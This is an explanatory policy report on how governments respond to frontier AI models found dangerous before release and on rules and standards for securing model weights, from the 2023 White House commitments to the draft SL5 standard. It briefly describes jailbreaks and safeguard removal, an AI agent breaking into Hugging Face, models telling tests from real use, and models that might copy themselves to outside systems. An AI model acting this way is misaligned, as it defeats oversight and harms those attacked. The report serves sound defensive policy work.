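# Government responses to AI models found dangerous before release, and duties to secure model weights

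## Release, access and weights: what a government can try to control

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers test these models before release, and since 2025 the tests have sometimes produced alarming results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, describes how several companies added extra protections to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of its skill at hacking. Governments have since responded with briefings, informal pressure, a voluntary review scheme, an export-control order and a signed accord, and members of the US Congress have drafted laws.

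A government can try to control whether a model may be released publicly, who may use it, or how its developer must protect the underlying files from theft. Rules about all three aim to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but a rule about one often does nothing to control the others.

### Weights, and two ways of offering a model

A model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that a training program adjusts repeatedly using examples. After training, they largely determine how the model responds to an input. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

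Anthropic and OpenAI offer their leading models as hosted services. The weights stay on servers the company controls, and users send requests through an app or another program and receive only the answers. Some companies also let customers adapt a model with their own data without giving them the weights. The company sees the traffic and can filter requests, correct a fault for all users at once, or close an account.

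The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Examples include Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The training code and data mostly stay private, so the common label "open source" is usually an overstatement. People who download the weights can run the model on their own machines without going through a company.

That can help defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the staff wanted a model to help them analyse the attack. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, they first tried hosted frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands and working exploit code. The staff then analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which they ran on their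 own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes a second benefit, which was that none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, left the company's systems. An attacker who downloaded GLM-5.2 could also have used it without a provider's filters and without sending data to anyone else.

The filters that got in the way are one kind of safeguard, a term that covers the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop users from drawing on a model's dangerous abilities. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. Someone who holds the weights hardly needs a jailbreak, because they can delete any filtering code that came with the model, and retraining it on harmful examples can undo its refusals. Developers have looked for defences that survive such tampering,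 and one is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. Bengio and colleagues put this at ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences that developers add later, though it may also deprive the model of useful knowledge.

Publishing model weights is also irreversible. Hugging Face or GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. If the developer later finds a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

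### How a developer reaches a dangerous-capability finding

A dangerous-capability finding is a judgement, by the developer or an outside tester, that a model could materially help cause severe harm. In principle, the developer decides beforehand what would count. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set thresholds and commit the company to particular measures if a model crosses one. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023. Anthropic (2026) called the policy voluntary when announcing its third version, and the company can change its own thresholds. It keeps a public log of the changes (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold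 for novel chemical and biological weapons.

To test a model's cyber abilities, testers have it find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and carry out the other stages of an intrusion, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to the next. Tests of biological abilities are more indirect. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using unpublished variants of a simple virus used in gene therapies. The strongest models beat specialized protein software without any special training for the task. That result is promising for medicine, but Anthropic also took it as a warning, because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Researchers can also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

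Deciding from test scores whether a model is dangerous takes judgement, and it has become harder. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it once was. Some findings of danger therefore mean only that tests have failed to exclude it, not that anyone has demonstrated it. A rule that took effect only on proof of danger would not have covered the companies that added safeguards in 2025.

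After a model is found dangerous, its developer can release it with safeguards, restrict it to chosen users, or withhold it from outsiders. Anthropic did the first two at once in June 2026, with one underlying model. It explained in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, that the model was too powerful for a single form to suit everyone. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. It released Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, only to trusted partners, which are organisations that may use a restricted model before, or instead of, the public.

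The safeguards on Fable 5 held up fairly well in testing. Anthropic invited outside hackers to break them, and the hackers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial trial. Anthropic conceded that probably nobody can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

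Withholding a model is the safest way to prevent misuse by customers, but the developer's own staff can still use it, and its weights are still stored on a server.

### Three decisions and one imaginary model

A hypothetical company has a new model that can break into the software that runs water-treatment plants. The weights are stored in two rented data centres, thirty engineers have access to them, and the company plans to open the service to the public in a month.

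If the government forbids only the public release, the company may still sell the model to a hundred business customers of its choosing, and one of them may employ a careless contractor. Something like this happened to Mythos Preview. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, notes that at least one group got unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. A ban on public release would also leave the data centres no more secure than before.

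A government can instead regulate who uses the model, for example by barring foreigners from the service, and still let the launch go ahead at home. But a foreign intelligence agency that can break into a data centre and steal the weights does not need an account, so this restriction does not hinder it.

A government could order a company to guard a model's weights as strictly as military secrets, and the company could fully comply yet still open the service to everyone. A customer who found a jailbreak could then get the model's help attacking a water plant, even though no one had stolen the weights.

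Release, access and custody are separate decisions, and developers' own plans already treat access and custody separately. When Anthropic set out a stricter tier of protection in October 2024, it listed classifiers and the response to jailbreaks separately from security measures, such as requiring more than one person's approval to reach the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders. Only publishing the weights settles all three decisions at once, because the model is then released, anyone can use it, and guarding the weights no longer serves a purpose.

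Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger one using only the stronger model's outputs. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that three US agencies had accused China-based companies of doing this to American frontier models. The defence is to control access by detecting suspicious accounts and cutting them off. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation.

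Controlling one model also does not stop another company from building an equally capable one. Just Security argued in the spring of 2026 that restricting Mythos Preview "only buys time", partly because Chinese developers had repeatedly matched American frontier models within months. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a government that holds back a single model gains some months in which defenders can repair their software. Those months may be quite valuable, but only if the weights do not leak in the meantime.

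### Why a stolen copy is worse than a misused account

A developer that hosts its model can watch for misuse. Every request passes through the classifiers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. When it discovers a jailbreak, it can change the classifiers, and when it identifies the user responsible, it can close the account.

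None of these controls apply to someone who steals the weights. The classifiers are separate systems on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights comes without them. The thief can remove the model's trained refusals by retraining it, as with an open-weight model. The developer has no log of what the thief asks, and cannot correct the copy, withdraw it or find out how many others exist. Bengio and colleagues compare the risks to those of open-weight release, potentially with none of the mitigations. Closed models are also more capable on average, and a thief has no reputation, customers or regulator to worry about. Attackers can also study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and a stolen copy of the model that the public uses should help them even more.

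Some facts weaken the argument for guarding weights. Running a frontier model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, so only states and well-funded groups could use stolen weights, though these are the thieves developers have most reason to fear. Hosted models have also been misused. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, though they got into only a handful. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. The argument for guarding weights rests more on how bad a theft would be, and on doubts about whether present defences would hold, than on any record of losses.

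The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the research institute RAND, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Security at that level is enough to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. Companies may be unable to close that gap alone, because they lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold.

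### The government bodies involved

In the United States that intelligence, and the legal powers that go with it, lie with several agencies. Some of them share work under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which places no duty on developers to guard their own weights. Five American and British bodies recur, along with one White House official:

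- The National Security Agency (NSA), the US military's signals-intelligence agency, decides under the order which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most US export controls and can require a company to obtain a licence before it sends particular goods, software or technology abroad.
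- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, tasks that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page now lists under the centre's new name.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal systems and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities.
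- The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House and, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), received an invitation from the Commerce Secretary in about April 2026 to help manage CAISI.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests frontier models and their safeguards, sometimes before release.

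CAISI, the developers' main point of contact in Washington, is small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By then, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

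## The first rules on securing model weights, 2023 to 2025

From July 2023 to December 2025, the US government, the European Union and two American states adopted the first rules on how AI developers protect model weights. Some of these rules require a company to reach a certain level of security. Others require it to disclose how it protects the weights, in a report to a government or in a published plan, so a company with poor security can comply by describing that security accurately. Most of the rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and by 2026 that limit had become a problem.

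### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on a list of voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

In one commitment, the companies agreed to treat "proprietary and unreleased model weights" as "core intellectual property". They would give access only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak the weights, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment.

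This duty nominally required a level of security, but that level was whatever the company already gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those badly could guard its weights just as badly. The commitments also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so they did not cover GPT-4's weights.

No agency checked whether the companies complied, and the White House set no penalty for failing to. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers, which might include one that broke a public promise like this, but that would protect model weights only indirectly. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and Congress still has not passed a law that does.

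### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing certain powerful models or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover who owned and possessed the weights, "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", how the companies protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

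The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, which a thief could remove.

A definition like this is hard to apply to a model that is still in training, so the order added a threshold for the amount of computation used. Until the Commerce Department settled the technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which would take about 12 days at their theoretical maximum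 speed to perform 10^26 operations. As of October 2023, no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations in training.

The Defense Production Act gave the government authority to require the reports, and the Commerce Department had begun to demand them by January 2024. In September 2024 its export-control bureau, BIS, proposed a regulation that would have made them quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

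Under the order, a company could have reported that it stored its weights unencrypted on a shared drive and still complied fully. The reports were still useful because officials could compare companies and pressure those with the weakest security. The revocation ended the government's ongoing claim to that information.

The order also asked the Commerce Department for advice on open-weight models. The department's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. Later rules on weight security have mostly not applied to published weights.

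### The AI Diffusion Rule, January to May 2025

A week before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it rationed exports of advanced chips by country, but it also put model weights on the US export-control list for the first time. The rule set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for what *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) calls "controlled models".

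A company needed a licence to send the weights of such a model abroad. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could usually rely on an exception, but BIS would normally refuse most others a licence. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. There is little point in stopping the export of a model when anyone can download a better one. The second exemption also adjusted automatically as open-weight models improved, so officials did not have to revise a numerical threshold.

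The rule mainly covered deliberate transfers. A developer that moved its weights to a data centre in Dubai was exporting them, but if it kept them in Virginia and a foreign spy copied them, only the spy would have broken the law. The rule set security standards for weights that companies stored abroad under its terms, but it did not require them to secure weights inside the United States, where the largest developers keep many of theirs.

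Penalties under export-control law include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, but nobody faced any under this rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections were mainly about the controls on chips, but the department dropped the controls on weights as well. It promised a replacement, and in June 2026 it used export controls again in an order aimed at two Anthropic models.

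### The EU's code of practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including American developers that offer their models in the EU. These developers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the word "adequate" gives security teams little guidance on what level they must reach.

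The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitment on weights. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance another way.

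Under the code, a company must protect a model against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft until it either publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It first writes a "Security Goal" listing the kinds of attacker it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company should expect given what the model can do. The company then puts in place measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists the expected measures, including an internal register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, and monitoring of who gains access. A company may substitute other measures if they serve the same purpose.

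A signatory must therefore meet a security standard, but it decides much of what that standard is. The code lists insiders as a threat but not foreign intelligence agencies, though a regulator could argue that any developer of a leading model should expect attacks by those agencies. An earlier draft set a firmer minimum, level 3 on RAND's scale, but the drafters removed it. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, for the same reason as the AI Diffusion Rule.

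The Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold does not belong in that class, and the Commission can add a model below it because of its capabilities or reach. The American rules that rely on 10^26 mostly do not allow regulators to add models below the threshold.

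On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, the maximum fine would be billions of euros. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months and had had little time to show what it considers adequate.

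### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original training run. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

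Such a developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles a list of subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires a company to publish a plan and follow it, but lets the company decide how strong the plan is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that what would count as a violation "remains legally unclear". An investigator can check the logs if a company promises that two people must approve every access to the weights, but has to argue about what "appropriate" means if the company promises only "appropriate" security. The law may therefore encourage vagueness, since a company with a more specific plan takes on more legal risk.

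SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and used it for espionage, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was killed or injured. The EU code handles this better, because its signatories must report a serious breach, including theft of a model's weights, within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

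New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", including protections against sophisticated attackers. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

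Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely. The amendments removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

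| Rule | Training operations that trigger it | Duty concerning weights | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | None; models beyond the 2023 frontier | Protect like the company's best trade secrets | Voluntary, no penalty |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (interim) | Report security measures to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Obtain a licence to export; meet standards for storage abroad | Abandoned May 2025 |
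| EU AI Act and code | 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Reach an "adequate" level, partly of the company's choosing | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a plan and follow it | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a plan and follow it | Starts January 2027 |

### What companies promised in their own frameworks

California enforces whatever a company has written, so the strength of its law depends on the companies' own documents. Most of those documents stem from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed them in December 2025. Six others had promised to publish frameworks but had not, including Mistral and Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made the promise.

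The assessors scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They scored each company's security target separately from the measures it described for reaching it, and some companies scored far higher on one than on the other.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored highest on security targets, with 90%. Its framework ties security to a model's capabilities, and at one level calls for protection that would make even a state-sponsored group highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Google DeepMind scored 75% for linking its capability thresholds to RAND's levels and explaining each pairing, although it only "recommended" stronger security in at least one passage. Meta also scored 75%. OpenAI came last with 10%, because it declined to state what would count as sufficient security.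 Anthropic had set no security target for the tier above the one it was then using.

Amazon scored highest on measures, at 74%. Its framework spends almost three pages on its security systems and names the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% each. Both described security for a lower tier of capability in detail but gave much less detail on the tier above, where a theft would matter more. Meta scored 10%, having said a fair amount about the security it wanted but very little about how it would achieve it. xAI and the South Korean company Naver scored zero. xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

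No company offered evidence that its measures would be enough to meet its target. Amazon came closest, with 50%, because it verifies some of its protections with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for having outsiders verify their security, and each scored 25%. Anthropic planned audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI required them for its "High" capability tier but gave no detail for the tier above.

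Companies can also change their commitments. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic first applied its stricter security tier to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to stop under that tier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks also let them take competitors' conduct into account. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. This reasoning has some merit for weights, since a thief who can steal the same abilities from a careless company gains little from robbing a careful one. But if every developer reasons this way, they will all lower their safeguards to the level of the most careless one.

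These scores measure what companies wrote. A company may protect its weights well but publish little, perhaps because it does not want to help attackers. A company can also write a good framework and ignore it. The assessors point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, or system card, despite a commitment to share its results. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped G42 write the framework that scored highest on security targets. The assessors scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. They left out a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because they considered the older policy more comprehensive.

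The wording of companies' commitments is what matters when judging laws like SB 53, because an Attorney General can hold a company only to what it wrote. In 2025, most companies had written little about weight security that anyone could check.

### The trouble with 10^26

Executive Order 14110, the AI Diffusion Rule, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models to cover. The threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, without having to judge what the model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early study of the idea, defended such thresholds as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. It also advised regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

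On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). As backslashN also noted, Anthropic confirmed that its figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts that too, so the figures are not low because Anthropic left it out.

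Anthropic may still be covered by California's law, SB 53. "Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same thread Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, argued that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the law's compute threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, but it must publish and follow a security plan only for models above the threshold. The law would not require it to protect the weights of a capable Claude model below the threshold, however dangerous they would be if stolen, though Anthropic could choose to guard them just as well. A developer whose models all fell below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53.

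Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion on the same day. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish warned that a cutoff of 10^26 FLOPs could miss fairly capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. McCandlish also acknowledged that developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's. So until a developer discloses its figures, outsiders cannot tell with confidence which of its models the law covers.

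The threshold is out of date mainly because training methods have improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less computation each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed the 2023 order would need roughly 4 × 10^23 by December 2026, far below even the EU's threshold. The estimate is rough and the rate may not hold for every ability, but even a fall much smaller than this 250-fold one would leave the threshold badly out of date.

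Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the figure to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that cover more of their own products. But at Epoch's rate, a tenfold cut would delay the same problem by only about 15 months.

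David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his argument that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that it could burden smaller developers and so help richer ones. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes the comparison with 10^27 look weaker. The worry about small developers is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's $500 million threshold already deals with much of it.

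A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because developers keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI has likewise concluded that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. These forecasts and Anthropic's disclosure support opposite changes, since rising budgets are a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it. No single number can do both. Measuring each model against the largest training run so far would keep the count steadier, but it would exempt an efficient model that was just as dangerous as a larger one.

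Governments could instead regulate models by what they can do, as Executive Order 14409 does with its classified threshold for cyber abilities. This seems clearly better for decisions about release, because the developer can finish testing first. It works less well for weight security. The weights exist from the first day of training, and a thief can copy them before anyone has tested the model, so a duty triggered by a dangerous result may begin too late. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for limits on AI development. It is available early, but it does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at writing code.

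So a rule about guarding weights probably still needs a compute threshold low enough to cover efficient models, and should probably apply only to developers that can afford the security. It also needs to let regulators add models that fall below the threshold, much as the Commission can.

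## What protecting weights requires: from the 2024 security levels to the 2026 SL5 standard

A government that orders a developer to guard its weights has to specify how well, and against whom. Officials and companies mostly do this with a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with 32 experts, including national-security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. Google DeepMind's framework uses the scale, as did an early draft of the EU's code of practice. RAND meant it as a rough guide, not a checklist for inspectors. In 2026 an industry task force published a first draft of a standard for the top level, SL5.

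### Attackers and their routes to the weights

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, so one intelligence agency can fall into different classes depending on how high a priority the target is. The first class is amateurs, and the second is professional hackers who go after easy targets. The third combines criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. RAND grouped insiders with criminals because stopping either takes a similar investment, though only some of the measures overlap. The fourth class covers the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies, and the most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year. The fifth covers the few operations those states give top priority.

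RAND then listed 38 ways to steal the weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run malicious code on a company's machines, steal an employee's credentials, break the system that checks those credentials, or go around it by finding a less secure copy of the weights. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the model's server run code. Others need physical presence or special equipment, such as tapping a cable, reading the faint signals that computers give off, or breaking in with weapons. An attacker can also compromise a supplier, bribe or blackmail an employee, or plant one.

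Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A company may encrypt its weights perfectly and still lose them because an engineer left a second copy on a test server. Some attack tools are also cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for each class of attacker. They judged eight to be feasible for states but not for the three lower classes. They agreed much less about states than about criminals. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores for states therefore rest largely on judgement, and RAND warned that they were more likely to be too low than too high.

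### What each level adds

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary good practice: multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Storage on servers only, never laptops; tracking of every copy; outside security reviews |
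| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through a narrow software interface; approval by more than one person; an insider-threat programme; decoys |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence; tightly restricted suppliers |

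At SL3, a company must assume that an attacker already has some way in, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw nobody else knows about. It needs two independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND raises the number to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

SL4 requires a bigger change, because a company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It may have to rebuild parts of its data centres. It also needs confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but the technology was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

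RAND defined SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it concluded that nobody could yet build such a system, and that building one would probably require help from the national-security community.

The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on reducing the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. A law that required "SL4" without listing the measures would leave a regulator to settle these arguments.

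### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to turn the top security level into specific requirements. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is dated March 2026 and was posted publicly in May. About 100 specialists contributed, including security engineers from frontier developers. The group thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy at Anthropic, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the result.

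The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure. It is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from running the model internally than from selling access, and foreign states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model. The draft therefore covers research secrets and the model's integrity as well as its weights. It also treats models that might try to copy themselves to outside systems as a kind of insider, but leaves specific defences to later versions.

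The design centres on a network with no connection to the outside world, where a developer would train and run its most sensitive models. Inside this network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", small isolated systems that each occupy a single building. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, and hardware would cap how much data could leave. Outside the enclaves, traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

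The buildings would follow ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold their most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are not allowed inside. Metal shielding blocks radio emissions that an eavesdropper might use to reconstruct what a computer is doing, and racks that process protected models get a second layer of shielding.

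AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the host computer. Each chip would refuse unsigned code, block the host from reading its memory, and encrypt everything it sent to other chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also leak data by combining several approved operations, none of which would leak it alone. Chipmakers need years to add such protections, and must include them before the chip design is final.

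Staff would fall into five levels of sensitivity. Those at the highest level could enter the secure area without an escort, but only with a second authorised person present. Applicants would fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company would screen them again every 13 to 18 months.

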